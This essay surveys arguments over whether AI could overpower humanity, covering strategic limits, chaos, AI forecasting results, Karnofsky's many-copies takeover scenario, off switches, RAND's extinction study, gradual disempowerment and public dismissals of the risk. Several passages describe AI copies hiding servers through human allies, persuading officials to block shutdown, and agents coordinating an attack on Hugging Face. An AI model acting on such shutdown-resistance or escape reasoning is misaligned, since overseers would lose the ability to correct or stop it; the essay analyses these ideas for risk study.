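### Short tasks and long strategies

A machine with access to everything might still be a mediocre strategist. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, Barak and Edelman distinguish work that others can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies that take years to evaluate. They expect AI to surpass people at much of the first kind of work, including hacking, but to have little or no advantage in running a company or a country.

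They therefore doubt that a fight between AI and humanity would be one-sided. An AI with long-term goals of its own would face people aided by "short-term" AI systems, which write code, find bugs and check plans but have no long-term goals. It could be sure of winning only if systems with long-term goals were much more powerful than any that people could build without such goals.

Barak and Edelman cite as evidence the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, but members of parliament scored about 0.7 above it and the heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they say, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the average.

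These figures suggest that leadership requires more than a high test score. But in the same data, the heads of larger companies scored higher than the heads of smaller ones, so test scores may still matter somewhat. More importantly, differences among Swedish men tell us little about a mind far outside the human range. Similarly, height may be a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, but a player four metres tall would still have a large advantage.

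Barak and Edelman also see an obstacle in training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for success. If the reward comes only after a long sequence of steps, the system may almost never reach it. If each step carries a 10 per cent risk of a dead end, the system gets through 10 steps about 35 per cent of the time, but through 100 steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. A system learning chess can return to an earlier position and try again, but one learning to run a company can't replay the last decade. Developers may get round the problem by rewarding intermediate steps or by training on short tasks whose skills carry over to longer ones. The length of task that AI agents can complete has grown quickly, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted, though a task that takes a person hours is very different from a ten-year campaign.

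Chess is also an awkward precedent for the human side of Barak and Edelman's contest. They mention in a footnote that teams of a person and a program used to beat programs alone. Then the programs improved so much that the person probably became superfluous. If the same happened in strategy, humans with AI advisers would do best to simply follow the advice, and their safety would depend on how trustworthy the advisers were.

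### Chaos and the length of a forecast

Barak and Edelman believe that returns to intelligence diminish over long periods because the world is "chaotic", though they use the word loosely. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson apply the mathematical theory of chaos. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they mostly assume that a superintelligence exists and ask what it could predict.

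As with the brain models that Landgrebe and Smith discuss, small errors in the forecast keep doubling. If the initial error is *e* and it doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it is *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Suppose that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size *E*. The forecast then lasts for

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by only 40 days. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. In practice, weather simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess from historical averages.

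*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) estimates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom has become a couple of centimetres, about the size of a bumper. Quantum physics prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position and motion exactly, so a superintelligence couldn't eliminate the initial error with better instruments.

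Heninger and Johnson think human brains are probably chaotic in some important ways. If so, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict how a person would respond to a threat or a promise, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. They don't conclude that intelligence is useless against chaos. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year can still say that January will be colder than July. But in some chaotic systems, even such averages shift unpredictably.

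### Steering without a long forecast

A controller can steer many chaotic systems without a long-range forecast by repeatedly measuring and correcting errors, as a sailor crossing an ocean checks her position and corrects her course. Suppose again that errors double every two days, and that the controller can bring the error back down to one unit every day. The error then never exceeds about 1.4 units. Without corrections, it would pass 1,000 units within 20 days.

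In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a commenter uses Heninger's own pinball example to argue against him. An expert player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can reach it, rather than calculating 12 bounces ahead. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, although its free motion is chaotic. A planner can also choose plans that work under many conditions, so it needs fewer predictions.

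To keep steering, however, the controller needs continuing access. Another commenter in the same discussion says that if manipulating a person took constant correction, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear their mind. Opponents can also make corrections of their own. If they react faster than the machine, or base some decisions on a coin toss, a small push from the machine may never build up into the intended result.

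In a contest, both sides face the same chaos. A general who can foresee the enemy's movements two days ahead has an advantage over one who can foresee them only one day ahead, even though neither knows who will govern the country in ten years. Small advantages can also add up. Someone with a 55 per cent chance of winning each of 101 independent, equally important contests has about an 84 per cent chance of winning most of them. The contests in real conflicts aren't so independent or equal in importance, and a single loss, such as a successful raid on its data centre, might defeat the AI.

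People have gained power despite the same unpredictability. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that the sceptic must therefore also show that people have already found nearly all the useful patterns in the world, leaving little for a machine to exploit. This is hard to show in general, but for one kind of judgement, researchers can measure how much is left to find.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

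Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting geopolitical events, because the remaining error is mostly due to chance. They therefore made a testable prediction that AI would not forecast these events meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools. They also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This second prediction is harder to test, and they note that experiments in which people give a £20 bonus to charity don't settle it, since people often give to charity anyway.

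In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people still forecast better than AI. It projected that AI would pass the combined forecast of its users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. In its seasonal competition, the Metaculus Cup, one ordinary language model with a news search came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, and another came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Systems built specially for forecasting did much better, taking first, second and fifth place in the Cup on 5 September 2026, as the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports.

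ForecastBench compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from them. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since estimated their performance by extrapolation, which becomes less reliable with time. It plans to collect new predictions from people in autumn 2026.

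Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, suspects that some systems are copying market prices. Its *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by the model GPT-4.5 correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the market prices the model had been shown. A system can score well by repeating what human traders think, without any judgement of its own. Copying explains the results less well when a system beats the people whose prices it could copy. Tournament rankings also depend partly on luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches, though he now thinks AI is close to human performance.

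The tournaments also provide little evidence about long-term strategy. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far are heavily weighted towards short periods, where Barak and Edelman expected AI to do well. Strategists also mainly need conditional forecasts, such as what the government will do *if* a bank fails. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts interviewed for that article thought the AI systems were still behind the best people.

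It is uncertain how much better than people AI could become at forecasting. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent, thinks that people may already be near the limit. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that much of the study was about sport, where leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep results uncertain. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70 per cent, but the improvement he estimates is modest. If traders gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that was going to happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54 and 62 per cent, by a calculation he admits is rough.

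So far, the evidence fits parity between AI and human forecasters better than clear AI superiority. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not yet failed, though it looks less safe than it did when people were comfortably ahead. If Alexander's estimates are about right, a machine might make better bets than its opponents thousands of times a day, even though no machine will predict politics as reliably as astronomers predict eclipses. But superforecasters have been better than most officials at forecasting politics for years without gaining control of any government, which supports the view that good judgement alone doesn't bring power.

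### Limits, delays and impossibility

None of these sceptics claims to have proved that AI could never take control. Kelly says he could be wrong, and puts the chance of some kind of runaway superintelligence at "greater than zero". Barak and Edelman say their claims are more likely true than false but "not mathematically proven facts". Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome, and call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled whether it would.

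If the sceptics are right about experiments and institutions, people will probably have longer to notice and fix problems. A delay of decades would be very valuable, but only if people used it. Obstacles also make any one plan less likely to succeed. A plan with five independent steps, each with an even chance of success, works about 3 per cent of the time, but 20 independent attempts at such a plan would produce at least one success about 47 per cent of the time. People would presumably improve their defences after a failed attempt, which would lower that figure. To prove that the chance of success is zero, a sceptic must show that some necessary step always fails.

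### Many copies of a human-level system

The limits on superior intelligence matter less if AI could overpower humanity without it. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that systems no more capable than people could do so by sheer numbers. He supposes that an AI can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes an enormous amount of computation and running it takes much less, so developers who have trained one can run a great many copies.

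His figures come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of advanced AI partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ basic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then:

- 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time;
- 10¹⁶ seconds is about 300 million years;
- so the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

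That number of AI copies is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces and reserves, and equals about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow as the copies earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently.

The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computation needed for training to the computation needed to run each copy, and both figures are guesses for a system that might arrive around 2036. The figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using the central estimate instead would give 30 million copies. If training also took a tenth as much computation, there would be 3 million, which is still a large skilled workforce. But 3 million copies of one mind may be worth much less than 3 million different people, because they share blind spots and a trick that fools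 one may fool them all. They also can't make a cell divide faster, so Kelly's objection applies to them too.

Karnofsky also assumes that the copies all want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. He states this assumption openly because his question is whether they could succeed. The Hugging Face attack shows that about 1,200 agents can coordinate through a message board, but not that hundreds of millions could keep a plan secret.

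Karnofsky disagrees most sharply with Barak and Edelman about the AI systems that people would use to defend themselves. Barak and Edelman count those systems on the human side because developers could build them without long-term goals. Karnofsky thinks many of them might join the attackers, and then a balance of power among companies and governments wouldn't protect anybody. Whether he is right depends on how people build and train those systems, so arguments about the limits of prediction or the pace of experiments don't settle the question.

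Karnofsky accepts that the copies would have a serious weakness, because they would run on servers that people could unplug. He expects them to try to protect themselves by recruiting human allies, renting property through those allies and hiding what the servers were doing.

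## The case that machines depend on people and can be switched off

Perhaps the most common-sense reason to think AI cannot overpower humanity is that people could unplug the servers, a weakness Karnofsky concedes. Software runs only on physical computers, and people supply the electricity, cooling and spare parts those computers need. People could therefore stop a dangerous system by withdrawing these supplies, and a system that destroyed its suppliers would soon stop working.

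This argument doesn't assume any limit on machine intelligence. A system could be a better mathematician and strategist than anyone alive and still stop when somebody cut the power. The argument also applies to almost any goal the system might have, because a machine that has to keep running to achieve its goal has a reason to keep the people who supply it alive. Instrumental convergence is usually used to support the fear of a takeover, but here it counts against a takeover that kills the people the machine depends on.

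### What machines need from people

Advanced AI depends on a complicated supply chain that no AI system could run today without people. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips. Both companies depend on mines, chemical plants, power stations and repair crews, as well as the farms that feed their workers and the schools that train them.

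Existing hardware would last for a while. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant human intervention. But software can only work around broken chips, not replace them. If a tenth of the chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, about 59 per cent would still work after five years and 35 per cent after ten. An AI system would therefore have years to find a substitute if it lost the chip factories, but a data centre without an electricity supply would stop once its batteries and generator fuel ran out.

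Without people, machines would need robots to do the physical work. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, roughly one for every 750 workers worldwide. Most repeat a few movements in a fixed place. At the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc, robots reportedly build other robots for up to 30 days without staff, but the factory still needs outside suppliers and human maintenance.

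Machines depend on people now, but this shows that AI *cannot* overpower humanity only if the dependence is permanent. Some necessary job would have to be impossible ever to automate, and nobody has identified one. No law of nature requires a human being to repair a power line, and companies are trying to build robots for such work. It may be reasonable to forecast decades of dependence, but showing that it is permanent would take a further argument, probably one about what machines can never learn to do.

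People would also have to remain able to withdraw their support, which is harder than it sounds because they don't decide together who gets electricity. Power companies sell to whoever pays, and their engineers rarely know what a customer's computers are doing. An AI system with money and a human front could buy what it needed from people who didn't know they were helping it, so it could depend on their labour without needing humanity's consent.

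People must also know what to switch off. The Hugging Face attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them. People did stop the agents, but a system that had spent that week copying itself onto other companies' computers would have been much harder to stop. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists resisting shutdown among the things AI would have to get much better at before it could cause a catastrophe, and kill switches among the safeguards people could build. An effective off switch therefore depends partly on engineering work that people could neglect.

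### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, led a study in 2025 of whether AI could kill everyone. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, which is close to claiming that AI could not cause human extinction. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out.

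Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, then tried to prove the hypothesis wrong. They asked whether an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change, which people often regard as threats to the species, to cause human extinction. They didn't ask whether an AI would want to. They also set a very high bar, because the collapse of civilisation didn't count. A few thousand survivors might eventually restore the population, and a disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

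The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They couldn't determine whether engineered disease was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out. Deliberate manipulation of the climate came closest to refuting their hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's description of this as "a true extinction threat", though the team was unsure what AI would contribute to it.

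They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

The last requirement is another form of the argument that machines depend on people. In the disease scenario, the RAND team expected that as people died, the infrastructure on which AI "currently depends" would almost certainly shut down while isolated communities were still alive. The word "currently" matters because a system with enough capable robots might be able to keep that infrastructure running without people.

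Vermeer concludes that it would be immensely difficult for AI to cause extinction and that it could not do so by accident, but that the idea isn't absurd. He thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. So even a team that was sceptical of the danger did not prove it impossible. Their method couldn't have done so, because examining three dangers can't establish a claim about all scenarios, though it could refute one.

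The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that warns the public about such dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that a superintelligence needn't limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. Vermeer claimed only that extinction would be very hard to bring about. The objection is weaker against that claim than it would be against a claim that extinction was impossible, especially as the reply doesn't describe a fourth method.

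### Ruling people without destroying them

The Observatory's better objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. This example makes conquest look easier than it is, because the German army was already fighting inside the country, and an AI would need something to take the army's place. But it does show that people can be subordinated with far fewer deaths than extinction would require.

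The occupation of the Netherlands also shows what can happen when people stop working for a ruler who relies on them. Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944 at the request of their government in exile. The Germans used their own staff to run the trains they needed most, and for several weeks they blocked food shipments to the western cities. This contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people that winter.

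If machines needed people to run the power stations, they would have less reason to kill them but more reason to dominate them, as in the Goldilocks zone that Bales describes. The claim that a system would destroy itself by destroying its suppliers is therefore a good argument against extermination, but it does not rule out forced labour.

### When people depend on the machines

People can also come to rely on machines too heavily to turn them off. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made this worry famous in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in 2000. He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy condemned the crimes but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

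Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. He expects people to let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without people deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for people to make intelligently, and the machines would be in effective control. People couldn't switch them off by then, because "turning them off would amount to suicide". If people do stay in control, he expects a tiny elite to run the large systems and no longer need everyone else's work.

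Bringsjord, who argued that machines can't climb the hierarchy of computational classes, calls Kaczynski's argument fallacious and says Joy's case fails for AI and robots. He accepts that the future may be dark but denies that anyone can know this from Joy's reasoning. He thinks people should fear what some humans may do with robots rather than the robots themselves.

Kaczynski's passage is weak as a prediction. He says only that humanity "might easily" drift into dependence on machines, and he doesn't explain why people would fail to notice or to keep backups, as hospitals keep generators. But a hypothetical counterexample is enough to challenge the claim that people can *always* switch machines off.

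The passage also assumes more about machines than it needs to. Switching off a country's electricity grid for a year would kill an enormous number of people, although the grid has no intelligence. Similarly, in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), Ragnar Fjelland accepts Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI but thinks that computers may still rule the world. He uses "rule" figuratively, to mean that technology changes the people who use it and that many influential people in Silicon Valley treat its progress as inevitable. He doesn't expect a revolt like the one in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots exterminate their makers.

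Fjelland's main example is what he calls the degeneration effect, in which people lose skills they no longer practise. In 1995 the satellite navigation antenna on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came out of position. The ship drifted off course for some thirty hours without the crew noticing, and ran onto a sandbar. He also cites a flight from Newark to Buffalo that crashed in 2009 (misprinted as 1989). The autopilot disengaged as the plane was losing lift, and the captain pulled the controls back when he should have pushed them forward. All 49 people on board died.

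A single crash can't show that automation had eroded the captain's skill, since pilots made fatal mistakes before autopilots were common. But if automation does erode skill, an off switch becomes less useful over time, even if it still works, because the people who would have to take over get worse at the job.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain more fully how such a drift might happen. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People control these systems explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy, and influence them implicitly because the systems need their labour and thought. A government that relies on citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers can't ignore them completely, and a company can't treat its workers so badly that they all leave.

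If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, this second source of influence weakens. People lose wages and their role in economic decisions, machines produce more of the culture that shapes opinion, and governments rely on AI to draft and apply the law. Each loss can make the others worse. For example, a state funded by taxes on automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, who then find it harder to defend their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become effectively irreversible without any AI system planning it. The result would resemble what Bales calls disenfranchisement, though it wouldn't be a takeover in his sense.

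One weakness of the off-switch argument is that it treats people's usefulness to machines, companies and governments as fixed. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to become less useful as AI improves.

The critique *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* finds the economic part of the theory unconvincing. People who lost their wages could still own companies and land, so the income from automated work would go to human owners by default. If AI systems did earn money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent. People with money would also still decide which films and books succeed. The critique estimates that scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what their owners want, are about ten times less likely than either scenarios in which a few people end up with nearly all the power or a catastrophe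 caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

Defenders of the theory answer that ownership may not be enough. The English aristocracy owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution and still missed out on much of the new wealth. They also point to competition. Suppose one group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and a rival group tells its AI to do the same while keeping people in charge. If the restriction puts the rival at any disadvantage, the first group will tend to win, but its human members may no longer control what the group has won.

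This works only if the contest is close and the loser can't survive. Rivals often coexist, and the leaders of a few companies and governments would have strong selfish reasons to agree on limits, particularly if they had AI advisers that honestly told them where they were heading. The critique adds that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, which a sudden seizure of power may not.

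In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI leave out organised opposition. He notes that the feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, as though societies never reflected on what was happening to them. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their savings and make it fail. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise provoke bans, strikes or political upheaval long before any machine was in control.

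Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that humanity will become powerless without a fight, but these aren't reasons to think it would win. If the critics are right that a few people would end up with most of the power, the off switch would still exist, but most people couldn't use it, and those who could might be the ones profiting from the machines.

### How much work people have already handed over

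Some of the most striking figures on delegation come from the AI companies. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic sells Claude and reported both figures itself, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

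Even if an AI writes a large share of the code, people may still be able to manage without it. Suppose programmers still make the 100 changes a week they made before, and an AI makes another 400. The AI's share is 80 per cent, but the programmers can do everything they used to do. If they make only 20 changes and the AI makes 80, its share is the same, but they may be losing practice. The published percentage doesn't show which of these is happening.

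People also still supervise much of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Software companies are an extreme case, since they build these tools and adopt them first. Other institutions change more slowly, so a hospital or a water company could probably still do without AI agents today. But Anthropic's figures suggest that when a task suits the machines, people can hand most of it over in little more than a year.

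### Persuading the people at the switch

An AI system wouldn't have to disable an off switch if it could persuade people not to use it. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money, which is a harder test than asking people whether they have changed their minds.

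Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to charity experiments applies here too, since giving to charity is very different from leaving a dangerous machine running. A ratio can also make a low success rate sound impressive. If a canvasser persuaded 4 people in 100, an AI three times as effective would persuade only 12.

Even a system that rarely persuades people could prevent its own shutdown, depending on how many officials must approve it. Suppose there are five officials, and the system has a 10 per cent chance of talking each of them out of it, independently of the others. If all five must approve the shutdown, the system needs to persuade only one, and its chance of doing so is about 41 per cent. If any one of them can act alone, it has to persuade all five, and its chance falls to 1 in 100,000. In practice the second figure would be higher, because the officials would talk to one another and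 hear the same arguments, so their decisions wouldn't be independent.

A system may not need to persuade people to keep it running if they already want to. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, and many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Nothing suggests that the model arranged this, and it was a commercial decision about a product nobody considered an immediate threat to humanity. Shutting down a system that ran hospitals or payments would meet far stronger resistance, much of it reasonable. A switch that any one official can use is the hardest for a machine to block, but it also lets one mistaken or malicious official cut off a service on which lives depend. People will therefore have stronger reasons to make a system difficult to turn off as they rely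 on it more.

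## The dismissal of AI takeover as science fiction

Searle, Kelly and the other sceptics discussed so far each say what would stop a machine from taking control. Many public figures dismiss AI takeover as science fiction or a hoax without saying what would prevent it. In 2026 the most prominent were Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and the American president, Donald Trump.

People who call AI takeover "science fiction" are applying a label, but they may have an argument in mind. They may mean that the idea comes from novels and films, that good stories make unlikely events seem likely, that past forecasts about AI were poor, or that too many things would have to go wrong for it to happen.

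### What Huang and Trump said

In July 2026 Huang called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that he urged policymakers not to act on an imagined future that was "just not true — it's science fiction". He put it more gently on the podcast No Priors, where he said many people grew up enjoying science fiction "but it's not helpful", as quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang*.

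CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* describes the 18 September interview in which Huang made his best-known remark. Huang said of 2030, "There is 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." He was answering Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who had written that AI developers believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The 0 per cent therefore applies only to the world ending in 2030, not to a takeover that leaves people alive or to anything that happens later. In *There's '0% chance' that world will end in 2030* (2026), King summarises Huang as saying that AI poses no extinction risk, which is broader than the words King quotes.

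The size of the risk depends heavily on the end date. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 every year, it would be about 0.4 per cent over four years but about 7 per cent by 2100. Someone could ignore the first figure and worry about the second without contradicting themselves.

Huang has also made broader claims that include no number or date. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia boss criticises 'cheap' AI doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that in Berlin on 22 October he called the warnings "cheap" and said it was "not true" that AI would end human civilisation. He told Fortune the same month that AI was "completely in our control", according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*.

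Yet Huang doesn't treat control as automatic. He has said that if AI companies insist their products can't be controlled, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). He told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had neither containment nor monitoring (*Nvidia-Chef Huang nennt KI-Warnungen lächerlich*, 2026). Nvidia now sells software meant to provide both. His remarks amount to a claim that people can keep AI under control if engineers do their work. Because that claim depends on how people respond, it supports the conclusion that AI will not overpower humanity better than the conclusion that it cannot.

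Trump made a wider claim on 14 September, when he wrote that AI taking over the world, destroying humanity "and all other things bad" was a hoax, in a post quoted by The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. In another post, reproduced in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026), he mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Trump meant that people are not all going to be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. That is a narrower claim than the one Trump wrote, and many people who worry about AI would agree with it.

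When Trump phoned Huang on stage and called the fear of AI a hoax, Huang didn't repeat the word. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that Huang instead called apocalyptic predictions "not grounded in science", which criticizes the evidence. Calling the fear a hoax also accuses the people giving the warnings of lying, because a hoax is a deliberate deception.

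### Interests on both sides

Both sides have something to gain. CBS News puts Nvidia's market value at $5.3 trillion, thanks to demand for the chips that run AI. When asked why Americans should trust him, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that the company's success depends on safe products. Hong (2026) points out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism* that rapid development helps Nvidia sell chips, but that more spending on protection against rogue agents would too. The New Republic reports that Trump's financial disclosures show he spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies with AI projects.

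Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say the companies' safety campaigns could entrench their market position. Huang has suggested that a company benefits when its customers are "hysterical about their product" (quoted in Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

Trump's and Huang's accusations are hard to reconcile. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. If he is right about the effect, they are arguing against their own interests, which usually makes people more credible. Huang suspects some companies of wanting regulations "to their advantage". The same rule can't both bankrupt and benefit the company that asks for it, though different companies may have different motives.

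If a chip maker would call AI safe whether or not it was, his saying so is not evidence that AI is either safe or dangerous. The same is true of a laboratory that would describe its product as frighteningly powerful in any case. Listeners who discount both claims still have to examine the arguments.

### An idea that comes from fiction

Stories about machines that overthrow their makers are older than electronic computers. In Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a society destroys its machines for fear of being ruled by them. Alan Turing, one of the founders of AI, mentioned the book in a 1951 talk when he said that once machines could think, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

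An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard read in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Wells also wrote about a time machine, and nobody has built one. Both ideas appeared in novels, so the difference between them lies in physics. Russell's coffee robot and the theorem of Turner and colleagues don't depend on fiction, so a critic has to find a mistake in the reasoning or show that it doesn't apply to real systems. Pinker and LeCun at least attempt this when they argue that people project human motives onto machines.

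Fiction may also mislead people about what the danger would look like, and someone who expects a takeover to resemble a film could overlook one that doesn't. Trump's post has robots marching into cities, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies and were trying to do well on a test.

### Vivid stories and poor forecasts

Psychologists have good evidence that stories distort judgements of probability. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities. That can't be right, because a break that comes with an invasion is only one way a break could happen.

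A detailed account of an AI takeover could have the same effect on its readers, so they should probably lower their estimates somewhat after reading one. But this research doesn't justify lowering them to zero, since a break in relations was still possible despite the forecasters' mistake.

Huang also says of people who predict doom that "their track record is horrible" (Scribner, 2026, *"Enough predictions": Jensen Huang unloads on AI doomsday fears*). The science writer Michael Shermer made a similar argument in *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017), which gives apocalyptic predictions a historical success rate of zero per cent. Nobody could observe a higher rate for predictions of human extinction, because a success would leave no one to record it. If ten such predictions each had a 10 per cent chance of coming true, all ten would fail only about 35 per cent of the time, but anyone alive to count would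 always find ten failures. The record is more informative about lesser disasters, and about forecasters who keep naming dates that pass without incident.

Forecasts about AI itself have been wrong in both directions, which is a reason to be less confident about any forecast, including a reassuring one. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov in a match until 1997. In 2021, forecasters commissioned by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI system to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The actual score was about 50 per cent. In his 2017 column, Shermer found comfort in the fact that AI had developed much more slowly than predicted, which would be much harder to say now.

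### A scenario with many steps

Shermer's best argument is that a takeover needs a long chain of events, and that breaking any link would prevent it. He quotes the robotics engineer Alan Winfield, who wrote in 2014 that there would be a problem only if:

1. people build AI equal to human intelligence;
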